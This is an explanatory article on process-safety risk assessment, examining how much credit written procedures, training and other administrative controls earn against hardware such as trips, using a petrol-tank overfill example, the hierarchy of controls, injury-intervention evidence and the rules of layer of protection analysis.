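# How much credit procedures and other administrative controls earn in process-safety risk assessment

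## How process plants reason about accident risk

Process safety is the branch of engineering and management that deals with large accidental releases of energy or dangerous substances, such as fires, explosions and toxic clouds at refineries, chemical plants, fuel depots and offshore platforms. Plants guard against these partly with hardware, such as valves that shut automatically, and partly with rules for people, such as written procedures, training, permits to work and contract terms. Engineers who assess the risk generally trust the hardware more than the rules, and when they put numbers on the protections, they often leave the rules out.

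Everyday workplace safety, which covers falls, trips, crushed fingers, electrocutions and vehicle accidents, is a different subject from process safety, though many companies handle both in one department. The Energy Institute's *Occupational safety vs. process safety* (2011), a briefing note from a professional body for the energy industry, warns against relying on the accident pyramid, an idea that goes back to H. W. Heinrich's 1931 book on industrial accidents. The pyramid places every major accident on top of many minor ones, which implies that reducing minor accidents should also reduce major ones. That holds only where minor and major accidents have the same causes. Tidying a ship's decks will reduce injuries of every severity from tripping and falling, but it won't change how the crew steers or stows explosive cargo.

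The usual example is BP's refinery at Texas City, where a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons during a restart on 23 March 2005. The hydrocarbons erupted from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180. According to the Energy Institute, investigators found that attention to occupational safety had given the company a false sense of security about its process hazards. Andrew Hopkins, quoted in the Institute's note, explains that most injuries and deaths at work come from personal hazards, so injury statistics mainly measure how well a company manages those. A plant can therefore go years without an injury and still be close to an explosion.

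A plant cannot learn its major-accident risk by counting accidents. Someone has to work out beforehand what accidents could happen. The Chemical Engineer's *Process vs Personal Safety* concludes that the search for process hazards needs structure because they are less intuitive than hazards such as a wet floor.

### A tank filling from a pipeline

One example is a fuel depot where a large steel tank receives petrol from a pipeline. The equipment in this example follows *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, drew up with industry and trade unions after a tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and the vapour exploded. Petrol that spills over the rim of a tall tank breaks into droplets as it falls, evaporates, and can spread along the ground as a flammable cloud.

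An automatic gauge measures the petrol level in the tank and displays it in a control room. The operator first works out how much room the tank has left, may dip the tank by hand to check the gauge, and sets the valves so that the petrol goes only to this tank. During the transfer, the operator checks that the level rises in this tank and stays constant in the others. The operator closes a valve when the petrol reaches the normal fill level. The filling procedure sets out these steps in writing.

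The high alarm is set above the normal fill level and usually takes its reading from the same gauge. It sounds when the transfer has gone further than intended. HSE is firm that operators should not use it to end ordinary fills, because that makes a backup part of routine operation. A separate sensor is set higher still, at the "high-high" level. On some sites this sensor only sounds a second alarm, but in the example it sets off a trip, an automatic action that closes a shut-off valve on the filling line whether or not anyone is paying attention.

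Each gap between these levels represents the time the liquid takes to rise through it. If the tank is 25 metres across and fills at 500 cubic metres an hour, the level rises about a metre an hour, so half a metre of empty tank takes about half an hour to fill. In that time an operator may have to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, get to the tank and close a valve by hand. HSE wants the time allowed to include hesitation, partly because an operator may expect criticism for shutting down a transfer.

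The last safeguard is the bund, a wall around the tank to hold spilled liquid. A sound bund keeps petrol out of the soil and rivers, but it does not stop a vapour cloud.

### What a hazard study records

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured way to identify what could go wrong with a design. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a team of about five to eight people, led by a chair from outside the operating company. The team includes the engineers who designed the process and its instruments and the manager who will run the plant. They work through the plant drawing one pipe or vessel at a time, applying a list of guide words such as MORE. For example, MORE applied to flow means more flow than the designer intended. The team then asks whether this could happen, what would cause it, whether it would be dangerous, whether the operator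 would know, and what safeguards are already in place.

For "more level" in the petrol tank, part of an invented worksheet might look like this.

| Cause | Consequence | Safeguards already in place | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator overestimates the room left in the tank | Overflow, vapour cloud, possible explosion; bund limits pollution only | High alarm; high-high trip | None |
| Level gauge sticks | Same | High-high trip (the high alarm depends on the stuck gauge) | Instrument engineer to look at ways of detecting a stuck gauge |
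| Operator sends the petrol to the wrong tank | Same, at a tank nobody is watching | High alarm and high-high trip on that tank | Operations manager to add a second check of the valves |

The team meets to find problems and leaves most of the solving for later. If they think the existing safeguards are good enough, they move on. They rely mostly on experience and judgement, and nobody has to state how often the trip would fail. A numerical assessment may follow for the more serious risks.

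Teams may save effort by recording only the items that need action, but the New South Wales Department of Planning wants safeguards recorded even where no action follows, so that nobody later removes one through ignorance. That is a good reason to fill the safeguards column generously, but the column can then grow into a list of everything helpful anyone could think of, which is a poor basis for calculating risk.

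### Running normally and catching a failure

*Are Your Credits Worthy?* (Lay, Long and colleagues, 2012) criticizes study teams for commonly filling that column with the wrong things. Lay, Long and their two colleagues worked for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, and took their definitions from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. A control keeps the process inside its normal range. A safeguard acts once a control has failed, either by interrupting the sequence that leads to the accident or by limiting the harm.

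The gauge, the operator and the filling procedure together make up the tank's control, which keeps the level where it should be during normal operation. The trip is a safeguard because it acts only after that control has failed.

Lay and colleagues' main example of a wrong entry is the "mechanical integrity program", the schedule of inspection and repair that keeps equipment in working order. A plant without one would be more dangerous, but the program doesn't itself stop a tank from overflowing. It keeps the trip fit to do so, and a team that lists both the trip and its maintenance has counted the same protection twice. Lay and colleagues want teams to ask instead what happens when maintenance falls behind. Some companies answer that an annual audit would catch the lapse, but OSHA's staff had seen an annual audit that verified inspections on roughly 1% of the process equipment.

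Teams should never list normal operating procedures or training as safeguards, because both describe how operators keep the plant in its normal range. Emergency procedures can qualify if they match what operators really do, operators have trained on them and can carry them out, and someone keeps them current. Hardware also needs scrutiny. One refinery claimed isolation valves as its means of containing a hydrocarbon release, but to close one of them an operator had to climb three 15-foot ladders and walk across a hot pipe.

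Whether a measure counts as control or as a safeguard depends on when it acts, so the same operator action can fall into either category. Closing the valve at the normal fill level is control, while closing it because the high alarm is sounding is an attempt at a safeguard. Whether that attempt deserves any numerical credit is a separate and harder question.

The word "control" has a wide and a narrow sense, which are easy to confuse. The International Electrotechnical Commission's HAZOP standard (IEC, 2016) defines a control as any measure that modifies risk, including policies, devices and practices. By that definition, the trip is also a control. The phrases "administrative control" and "engineered control" use the wide sense, while OSHA's staff use the narrow one.

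### Frequencies, probabilities and factors of ten

An assessor needs two kinds of numbers to judge whether the safeguards are enough. The first is a frequency, or how many times a year something goes wrong. A frequency suits anything that works continuously or often, such as the ordinary control of the tank's level, because a failure there is soon noticed.

A trip, by contrast, may sit idle for years with a seized valve, and the fault stays hidden until a test or an emergency. The useful measure for such equipment is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it is needed. A PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands. HSE's *Control systems*, a technical guide for assessors of major-hazard sites, uses PFD for safety systems that have to act no more than about once a year and failure rates for those that act more often.

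Because the fault is hidden, the PFD depends heavily on testing. Lay and colleagues recount a case from a chlorine unloading station where operators tested the emergency shut-off valves every day by pressing the button but never checked that the valves closed. Corrosion products had built up inside, and when a hose failed, the valves stayed open and a large chlorine release spread beyond the site.

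Analysts multiply the frequency of an event by the probability that each protection fails on demand (PFD). Suppose a tank's normal filling system lets the level run past its stopping point once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A trip with a PFD of 0.1 fails to stop one in ten of these, which leaves 0.01 overflows a year, or one in a hundred years. A second, equally good protection reduces that to one in a thousand years, provided that the two do not fail for the same reason. In other words, about one in a thousand such tanks would overflow each year. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the formal version of this calculation, with its own tests for which measures may be counted. A measure's credit is the factor by which it lowers the estimated frequency, so each protection here earns a credit of ten.

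The starting figure of once in ten years is close to the lowest the rules permit. HSE does not let an assessor claim a rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, however well it has performed, unless the company designs and runs the whole system to the standard for safety equipment. That limit is roughly one failure in eleven years of continuous running.

The numbers are round because LOPA began as a simple and deliberately cautious method, and in its basic form assessors estimate each factor only to the nearest power of ten. Some companies now use more detailed analyses as inputs. The bands HSE uses to judge the result are also set at powers of ten. For example, an accident that would kill between 11 and 50 people is "broadly acceptable" only if it is expected less than once in ten million years.

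Risk estimates are also too uncertain to justify finer figures. In the European ASSURANCE project, seven well-qualified teams assessed the same hypothetical ammonia store. Lay and colleagues report that the teams' estimates of frequency and consequence typically differed by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. With that much scatter, there is little point in debating whether a trip fails once in twelve demands or once in fifteen.

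The drawback of this rounding is that a measure earns either no credit or at least a factor of ten. An assessor who gives the filling procedure the least credit available cuts the calculated frequency of an overflow by 90%, as much as the trip did in the calculation above. Deciding which measures qualify for credit therefore matters a great deal.

The tank's trip is a safety instrumented system. Its sensor, logic unit and final element, such as a valve, bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. International standards sort these systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 1 the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is between 0.1 and 0.01, and it falls by a factor of ten at each higher level. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects large petrol tanks to have overfill protection of at least SIL 1, preferably automatic and separate from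 the level gauge.

### Rules and hardware

Administrative controls, also called procedural controls, work by instructing people, through measures such as procedures, training, permits, warning signs and contract terms. An engineered control, such as the trip or the bund, is a physical or automatic measure that works without anyone having to remember or obey a rule. Safety professionals commonly rank measures in five levels, with administrative controls second from the bottom.

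Controls can be administrative or engineered, and either kind can be part of normal running or a safeguard. A filling procedure is an administrative control used in normal running, while an emergency procedure is an administrative control that can be a safeguard. An automatic level controller is an engineered control used in normal running, and a trip is an engineered safeguard.

Equipment is seldom purely one or the other. Even the bund has a drain for rainwater, and it holds petrol only if somebody has closed the drain valve afterwards. Many pressure vessels have a relief valve, which opens to let out excess pressure. On some of them, a second valve in the same line will cut off the relief valve if someone leaves it closed. Lay and colleagues note that failures to ensure relief valves stayed available were among the violations OSHA cited most often in its refinery inspection programme.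 A padlock can hold the second valve open, but it is harder to classify than the bund. Although it is solid steel, somebody has to fit it, and somebody with the key can remove it.

A paper checklist seems easy to classify as an administrative control, since anyone can tick every box at the end of a shift. An electronic checklist that kept the filling valve shut until every entry was complete would not be purely administrative. With an alarm, electronics detect the problem and a person responds. HSE counts a high-level alarm by itself, even one independent of the gauge, as only part of a protection, because a person or a system must still decide what to do and stop the flow.

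## The hierarchy of controls and the evidence for its ranking

Safety professionals call their usual five-level ranking the hierarchy of controls. A widely used version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the American government's research agency for workplace safety. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists the levels from most to least preferred:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
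2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink in place of solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard from reaching workers.
4. Administrative controls are work practices that make exposure shorter, rarer or weaker. NIOSH's examples include training, job rotation, rest breaks, restricted access and changes to the speed of a production line.
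5. Personal protective equipment is what workers wear, such as gloves and respirators.

Chemical engineers use a related order with four categories: inherent, passive, active and procedural. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) attributes it to a 1996 publication by the Center for Chemical Process Safety. An inherent measure removes or reduces the hazard itself. A passive measure works without anything having to move or switch on. Primatech's *Hierarchy of hazard controls*, a consultancy's guide, gives a tank's bund as an example. An active measure has to detect a problem and respond. Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* describes a switch that stops a tank's feed pump when the liquid comes within a foot of overflowing.

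For the petrol tank, the two orders line up roughly like this.

| NIOSH level | Process-safety category | Example at the petrol tank |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Inherent | Supply customers straight from the pipeline and store no petrol |
| Substitution | Inherent | Store a less volatile fuel |
| Engineering | Passive | Bund |
| Engineering | Active | High-high trip |
| Administrative | Procedural | Filling procedure |
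| Protective equipment | No separate category | Flame-resistant clothing |

The measures in the top rows are often impractical. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reviewed the Buncefield accident in this order and noted that direct pipelines would have made the depot simpler but might not have been commercially viable. The table also shows a weakness of ranking measures by type, because it places the bund above the trip even though only the trip can prevent a vapour cloud.

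The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) calls inherent and passive approaches the most robust and reliable, but it also says that a plant needs all four categories and that the boundaries between them are blurred. Engineers can disagree, for example, about whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safer or passive. AIChE considers the label unimportant, which is reasonable as long as nobody uses it to decide how much to rely on the reactor.

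### From factory air to safety law

The ranking began in industrial hygiene, which deals with dusts, fumes and other health hazards at work. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reports that safety specialists later extended it to the physical hazards that cause accidents. The two settings differ in how often a control is needed. Workers in a dusty room have to follow a rule about masks all day, while a tank may need its overfill protection once in ten years.

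Chemical engineers usually credit the idea of starting with the hazard itself to Trevor Kletz, who argued in a 1977 lecture that what a plant doesn't have can't leak. But the practice is older. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) counts Alfred Nobel's dynamite of 1867 as an early case, because Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it in another material.

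ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, requires organisations to use the same five levels to reduce risk. The 2018 text puts "reorganization of work" on the same level as engineering controls, although NIOSH counts job rotation as an administrative control.

The general American rule on airborne contaminants departs further from the five levels. Paragraph (e) of 29 CFR 1910.1000, as reproduced in the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Subpart Z Toxic and Hazardous Substances*, requires employers to first use "administrative or engineering controls" wherever feasible. Employers may use protective equipment only where those controls cannot achieve full compliance. The rule ranks protective equipment last but does not rank engineering controls, such as a ventilation hood, above administrative ones, such as a work schedule. The wording still stood in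 July 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors federal regulations.

Suppose the limit for a vapour is 100 parts per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift, and the concentration beside a machine is 150. A worker who stands there for the whole shift exceeds the limit. If two workers each spend half the shift there and the other half in clean air, each averages 75. The employer has then complied with the wording of paragraph (e), although the concentration beside the machine has not changed and two workers are exposed instead of one.

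This pairing is long-standing. OSHA (1993) restored the old text in substance after an appeals court ruled against its 1989 revision of the limits, and the construction rule, in FindLaw's copy, has the same pairing. Other American standards are stricter. J. J. Keller (2024), a compliance publisher, notes that some specifically require engineering controls where feasible, so employers have to read each one individually. OSHA's own advice, in *Hazard Prevention and Control*, rates all five levels from most to least effective, but whether American law ranks procedures below hardware depends on the standard.

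### An order, an average and a particular case

People use the hierarchy to make three different claims. The first is that people should consider options in order, checking whether they can remove a hazard before they write a rule about it. The second is that measures higher in the hierarchy prevent more harm on average. The third and strongest is that, in a given plant, a particular piece of hardware will be more reliable than a particular procedure.

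NIOSH has changed how it describes the ranking. The 2016 edition of its *Hierarchy of Controls* stated that administrative controls and protective equipment had "proven to be less effective than other measures". The current page gives a preferred order "based on general effectiveness" and adds that the lower levels can be effective too.

The advice to consider controls from the top of the hierarchy down needs the least evidence. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being designed, but become difficult once it exists. A team that begins with the procedure may never return to the design. Starting at the top also doesn't oblige a team to choose the highest-ranked control, since OSHA's *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025) has employers check whether a control suits the hazard, whether it is reliable and durable, and what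 it will cost over time.

Testing the claim about averages requires studies that count injuries, and testing the one about a particular plant requires evidence from that plant. Layer of protection analysis assesses particular cases, and there are separate reasons why it gives no credit to procedures.

### Why procedures rank low

Procedures usually need somebody to act every time. The University of Washington training course *7500 Module 4 Hazard Prevention* says that an administrative control doesn't protect people if they don't follow it. A worker who follows a rule 99% of the time and meets the hazard a thousand times a year will still be unprotected about ten times.

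Some administrative controls need only one decision. For example, a manager can slow a production line once and everyone on the line benefits. But people have to decide to use much hardware each time they need it. Dyreborg and colleagues describe a medical centre that acquired mobile lifts so that staff would no longer have to lift patients by hand. Staff made little use of the lifts, and the injury rate barely changed (a rate ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no change).

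Procedures also tend to decay when nobody supervises them, as Dyreborg and colleagues note about administrative controls in general. In one programme they reviewed, a hospital combined training, lifting equipment and new policies to reduce back injuries. The injury rate fell while managers were introducing the programme but fell less afterwards, as funds and interest waned. But hardware decays too, often out of sight, as the corroded chlorine valves showed, and a rule can remain effective for years if supervision continues. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the rate was still low ten years later. This is a simple before-and-after count at one company, but the rule combined the two lowest levels of the hierarchy, administrative controls and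 protective equipment.

The remaining reason is that a procedure leaves the hazard in place. A 2008 version of OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* said that engineering controls act on the hazard at its source, whereas other controls generally focus on the exposed employee. This is a strong argument for elimination but a much weaker one for preferring a trip to a procedure, because the tank still holds thousands of tonnes of petrol either way. Changing the hazard can also create a new one. The University of Washington gives the example of NMP, a solvent that replaces methylene chloride but has hazards of its own. OSHA's *Hierarchy of Controls Worksheet* has a column for new hazards at every level, including elimination.

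The need for action at every exposure is therefore the best of the three reasons. But it distinguishes measures that depend on a person's decision from measures that don't, which is not quite the same as distinguishing administrative controls from engineered ones.

### What injury studies found

The broadest test so far is the review by Dyreborg and colleagues, published by the Campbell Collaboration. They searched for studies up to July 2015, screened more than 60,000 records and kept 100 studies of 120 interventions. Sixteen studies were randomised trials, 30 were before-and-after studies with a control group, and 54 tracked injuries over time, often without a separate control group. The reviewers rated the evidence as high quality for 38 of the interventions and low quality for 50.

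Most results are odds ratios. The odds of injury are the number of people injured divided by the number not injured. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the intervention halved those odds. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

| Intervention | Type of study | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws | Before and after, with controls | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |
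| Engineering controls, first year | Pooled, before and after, with controls | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Safety training and site visits for loggers | Injuries tracked over time | 1.00 (0.44–2.27) |
| Teaching and education, first year | Pooled, before and after, with controls | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Back-care training for postal workers | Randomised trial | 1.11 (0.90–1.37) |
| Enforcement of safety law, one to three years | Pooled, before and after, with controls | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |

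Both logging results come from West Virginia, so they make an unusually good comparison. Companies that bought the machines cut the odds of injury by nearly three-quarters, while the training initiative had no detectable effect. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that their results agree with the hierarchy, and add that training still matters but isn't effective without other measures.

There are some contrary results. Swedish telephone workers who took nearly eight hours of practical driving training had fewer accidents over the following two years (0.60, range 0.43–0.83). Group discussions among drivers at the same company did slightly better (0.53, range 0.36–0.77). However, management had also promised to act on the drivers' suggestions, and the reviewers suspected the discussions might have changed how drivers reported accidents.

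Two studies directly compared hardware with training or discussion. Among young workers who opened boxes with blades, a safer cutter did better than training (0.51 against 0.91). In a randomised trial on needle injuries in hospitals, discussions with staff did better than safety needles (0.45 against 0.72). Direct comparisons like these are the kind of evidence most needed, but the two results point in opposite directions. Neither is conclusive, because all four intervals include 1.

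The review's largest gap on procedures is that only two of the 120 interventions were administrative controls as the reviewers defined them, meaning organisational policies and procedures. One was a crime-prevention package for liquor stores that included better lighting, and the other was a set of hygiene precautions for nurses. The reviewers rated the evidence on administrative controls "insufficient". The case against procedures therefore rests largely on evidence about training, which NIOSH counts as administrative but the reviewers classed under attitudes and behaviour. The review also provides little evidence on the order of the top three levels, because the reviewers treated elimination and substitution as kinds of engineering control. For example, they counted tree-cutting machines as an engineering control, although the machines are really a substitution.

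The evidence is better on whether a measure should depend on a worker's choice. Needle injuries fell by 51% at a hospital that introduced safety devices and removed the old needles, and by 22% at another where staff could still use the old devices. The reviewers call hardware "passive" if it works without a decision to use it, and the pooled odds ratio for such hardware in the controlled studies was 0.31 (0.24–0.42). In the studies that tracked injuries over time, the figures were nearly the same for passive (0.58) and active (0.55) hardware, although the reviewers read those studies as favouring passive hardware too.

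"Passive" has another meaning in process safety. Chemical engineers call an automatic trip active, but it is passive by the reviewers' definition because nobody has to choose to use it. The reviewers' results give some support for preferring a trip to an alarm that an operator must answer, but they don't show that a bund is better than a trip.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to major accidents. The largest specific groups were needlestick and overexertion injuries, which process-safety specialists would call personal hazards. Only four studies looked at deaths, and none came from the offshore industry. It is also unclear whether the advantage of engineering controls lasts, because the reviewers found limited evidence of a small effect beyond three years.

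Newer work has not filled the gap. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers’ Safety* (2024) found only three studies with safety outcomes, each on a different kind of intervention, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

### The objection from hospitals

Hospitals borrowed the hierarchy from industry, and *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) examines whether it suits them. Four clinical teams in British hospitals had searched their own work for hazards, such as delays in treating sepsis and medication errors. The teams planned 42 controls, of which the researchers classed 35 as administrative, six as engineering and one as substitution, using NIOSH's levels.

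Liberati and colleagues think the fault may lie in the ranking rather than, as a defender of the hierarchy would say, in the hospitals' choice of weak measures. They argue that the ranking groups unlike measures together, so that a lecture and a realistic group simulation both count as "training". It also does not account for whether a measure fits the problem. If staff make a mistake because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may do more than new equipment. The ranking also leaves out whether senior clinicians support a change, which often determines whether the change lasts.

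Their list of controls supports the complaint about lumping. The administrative group included a trolley stocked with equipment for treating sepsis, quieter surroundings for key tasks, and more senior nurses on the wards. Two researchers sorted the 42 controls separately and agreed on 36 of them (85.7%) before discussing the other six. The engineering group included prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it, so catching an error still depended on the pharmacist.

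The study did not measure whether any of the 42 controls reduced harm, so it can't show that the administrative ones worked. It is better read as a persuasive argument that the labels are too coarse to predict success. Resilience engineers go further and object to treating human adaptability mainly as a weakness. The ranking is still used in British hospitals. *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, a 2026 paper, describes a national course that encouraged the more than 650 patient safety specialists enrolled to judge safety measures by the hierarchy.

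### A neglected interlock and a practised check

An interlock is an automatic device that prevents or stops an operation when conditions are unsafe. The hierarchy ranks a level switch that stops the petrol tank's filling pump above a check of every transfer by two operators, even if nobody has tested the switch for ten years. In this check, one operator works out the room left in the tank and sets the valves. The other dips the tank and traces the pipework without seeing the first operator's figures, and filling starts only if the two agree.

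An example with invented figures shows when that is wrong. Suppose the switch develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average. If it is tested yearly, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the chance that the switch is not working at any given moment is about 2.5%. After ten years without a test, that chance is about 40%. A second operator who misses one in ten of the first operator's mistakes has a 10% chance of failure, which is about a quarter of the untested switch's but four times that of the switch tested yearly.

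The comparison overstates the value of the check in one respect. The check catches mistakes in planning a transfer, but it can't help if the gauge sticks halfway through, when a working switch would still stop the pump. The 10% also depends on the second operator actually measuring, and on a short-staffed night the second operator may just copy the first one's figures.

The plant can also learn more from testing the switch than from testing the check. A technician can raise the float and see whether the pump stops. A supervisor can plant a wrong figure and see whether the second operator catches it, but operators who suspect a test are likely to look harder than usual. If the plant has let its switch go untested for ten years, it may not supervise the check carefully either. It makes sense to keep the check and test the switch, which would take an afternoon.

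## Why layer of protection analysis excludes procedures and training

An assessor using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) usually gives no credit for a second operator who catches nine in ten mistakes in a tank-filling plan. That operator fails no more often than the weakest automatic trip allowed under LOPA, which would get credit for reducing the risk tenfold. The filling procedure and the operators' training would get no credit either. LOPA's rules exclude such measures from the list of protections for reasons that have little to do with their low rank in the hierarchy of controls.

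### From company methods to a textbook

Chemical companies once had no agreed way to decide how many protections were enough. Sometimes the loudest or most persistent person decided, according to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the first textbook on the method, from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). CCPS's 1993 guidelines on automation outlined a way to work out how reliable a trip needed to be, and several companies then developed the idea separately. They presented their methods at a conference in Atlanta in October 1997, where attendees agreed that the method needed a book. CCPS formed a team from Dow, DuPont, Union Carbide and other companies to write it.

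Some of these companies wanted a defence against having to install unnecessary trips. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, explain that early standards would have required a trip of a certain quality for a given hazard, largely regardless of the plant's other protections. William Bridges and Arthur Dowell were principal authors of the 2001 book and now work as consultants. A method that lets a plant omit a trip because of its other protections needs strict rules about which protections count.

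Two companion volumes followed. The first, from 2014, covers enabling conditions, which must already exist for a failure to lead to an accident, and conditional modifiers, which are probabilities that apply after a release, such as the probability of ignition. The second, CCPS's *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers* (2015), lists example causes and protections with a number for each. Bridges was the main author of the 2015 volume until 2012, but he and his colleagues now criticise both books for setting dangerous precedents. They also think companies overuse the method. Its originators expected assessors to apply it to 1% to 5% of the scenarios found in a hazard study, but some companies now apply it to all of them.

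### The tank calculation

LOPA takes one cause and one consequence at a time and multiplies:

accident frequency = initiating-event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The initiating event is the failure or error that starts the sequence. Each PFD (probability of failure on demand) belongs to an independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard that passes LOPA's tests. The formula takes only one frequency. Bridges and colleagues point out that analysts who enter a second one get a meaningless answer, in accidents per year squared.

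The figures below are illustrative, but they match typical values in *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course from the consultancy Kenexis. In this example, the alarm has its own sensor and does not depend on the gauge.

| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge fails while the tank is filling | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Operator fails to respond to the separate alarm | 0.1 | 0.01 a year |
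| Automatic trip fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 a year |
| Target | | 0.00001 a year |

The tank would overflow from this cause once in 10,000 years, but the target is once in 100,000 years. The gap is wider than that because HSE expects assessors to add the frequencies for every cause of an overflow before comparing the total with the target.

Under LOPA's rules, the depot's manager can't close the gap by taking credit for a better filling procedure. Suppose the manager proposes one with clearer steps and a training session, and assigns it a factor of 0.1. Counting that factor would lower the result to 0.00001, and the depot would meet its target for far less money than a trip ten times as reliable would cost.

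### Seven attributes of a protection layer

The 2001 book had three rules for a protection layer, which had to be effective, independent and auditable. AIChE now lists seven core attributes, and Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* explains most of them along these lines:

1. Independence means that the layer works whatever started the sequence and whether or not other layers have failed. A stuck gauge does not affect a trip with its own sensor.
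2. Functionality means that the layer can stop the sequence in time, under real conditions and in every operating mode where the accident could happen. The trip has to close the valve before petrol reaches the rim.
3. Integrity means that the layer's design and management justify the PFD the assessor claims for it.
4. Reliability means that the layer is likely to go on working to its specification for a stated period.
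5. Auditability means that somebody can check, from tests and records, that the layer works and achieves its PFD.
6. Access security means that physical barriers and rules make it hard to alter the layer by accident or without permission.
7. Management of change means that people formally review and approve any modification before they make it.

A filling procedure can do well on the last two. The depot can lock the master copy and require a manager's signature on every revision. But these controls protect only the text, and an operator can still depart from it. Auditing has the same weakness, since it's easier to check that the control room has the latest version than that the night shift follows it. The procedure does worst on functionality. If the gauge sticks and the petrol keeps rising, nothing happens until a person notices.

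Access security and management of change are largely administrative, so an assessor who follows the rules relies on procedures throughout the calculation without giving any of them separate numerical credit.

### The usual exclusions

CCPS lists training, procedures, signs and maintenance among the safeguards that assessors should not usually count. Kenexis likewise tells its trainees not to use training or preventive maintenance as a layer. Training and signs help people act correctly, just as maintenance helps the trip work, so none of them is a separate protection.

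Not everyone follows the list. A conference presentation on AIChE's website counts standard operating procedures as preventive layers, alongside alarms and trips. The publisher's description of the 2015 CCPS volume mentions that companies typically take credit for administrative procedures. It also includes a category of layers that prevent the initiating event, with better maintenance as the example. The description suggests that the exclusion has never been universal, although catalogue copy is weak evidence about engineering rules.

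An early worked example also gave credit to procedures. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduced it from a November 2000 draft annex to the international standard on safety instrumented systems. In the example, a reactor loses its cooling water once in ten years. The assessors allow a factor of 0.1 for a management-of-change procedure that keeps unsuitable electrical equipment, and so sources of ignition, out of the area. They allow another 0.1 for procedures that restrict access. These two factors reduce the estimated frequency from once in 100,000 years to once in ten million years.

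In the draft, the two factors are the chance of ignition and the chance that somebody is nearby. These were later called conditional modifiers, but the assessors listed them among the protections. The draft gives no credit to the reactor's operating instructions, the nearest equivalent of the filling procedure.

### The case against the filling procedure

The refusal to count the depot's new procedure has four premises:

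1. A layer must detect and stop a sequence that has already begun, and a procedure does neither.
2. The calculation already includes the procedure's effect, so a separate factor would count it twice.
3. The procedure fails for the same reasons as the error it is meant to prevent.
4. Nobody has measured how often it fails.

### Stopping a sequence that has begun

Kenexis's course teaches that protection layers act only after an initiating event has occurred, rather than preventing it. Most steps in a filling procedure are for normal operation, so they do not address a gauge that sticks two hours into a transfer.

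Layer of protection analysis excludes written procedures, training and signs in principle, because none of them can itself perform an action such as closing a valve. More data would not change this.

However, AIChE defines a layer as a "device, system, or action", so an action described in the procedure might qualify. Suppose the new procedure requires the operator to dip the tank by hand every half hour and close the valve if the dip reading differs from the gauge reading. This would detect a stuck gauge and stop the filling, much as a response to an alarm would. The assessor should judge the dip as an operator action and not reject it just because it is written in a procedure.

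### Counting the same effect twice

The objection about double counting is clearest when a person's mistake starts the sequence. *LOPA and Human Factors*, a paper from Bridges's consultancy, lists training, knowledge, skills, and the accuracy and clarity of procedures among the things that determine how often people make errors. Suppose the depot's records show that operators overestimate the room left in a tank once in ten years, or 0.1 times per year. They were following a written procedure, so that frequency already includes its benefit. If the assessor multiplies by another 0.1 for the procedure, the calculation implies one such mistake in a hundred years instead of the recorded one in ten.

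Double counting is less obvious when the gauge fails, because a filling procedure does not affect how often a gauge sticks. It still occurs because the other factors also reflect procedures and training. For example, Kenexis credits an operator's response to an alarm with a factor of 0.1 only if the plant has procedures and training for that response, so an extra factor for training would count the training twice.

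The trip's PFD also depends on procedures. In *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, Dowell includes the surrounding isolation valves and bypasses within the boundary of a layer, along with the procedures for checking those valves. If technicians leave the depot's trip bypassed 2% of the time, its PFD is about 0.03, not the 0.01 the assessor assumed. A good procedure for removing bypasses brings the PFD back towards 0.01.

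Relief valves show how large this effect can be. Plants often seal and tag open the isolation valves next to a relief valve. Bridges and colleagues report that in several company studies the relief valves had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02, while the chance that somebody had left an isolation valve closed, despite the seal and tag, was between 0.01 and 0.04. The committee for the 2015 volume therefore set the PFD of the relief valve and its isolation valves together at 0.1. A site can claim a lower PFD if independent audits show that people leave the isolation valves closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs something more dependable, such as an interlock that prevents start-up until the valves are open.

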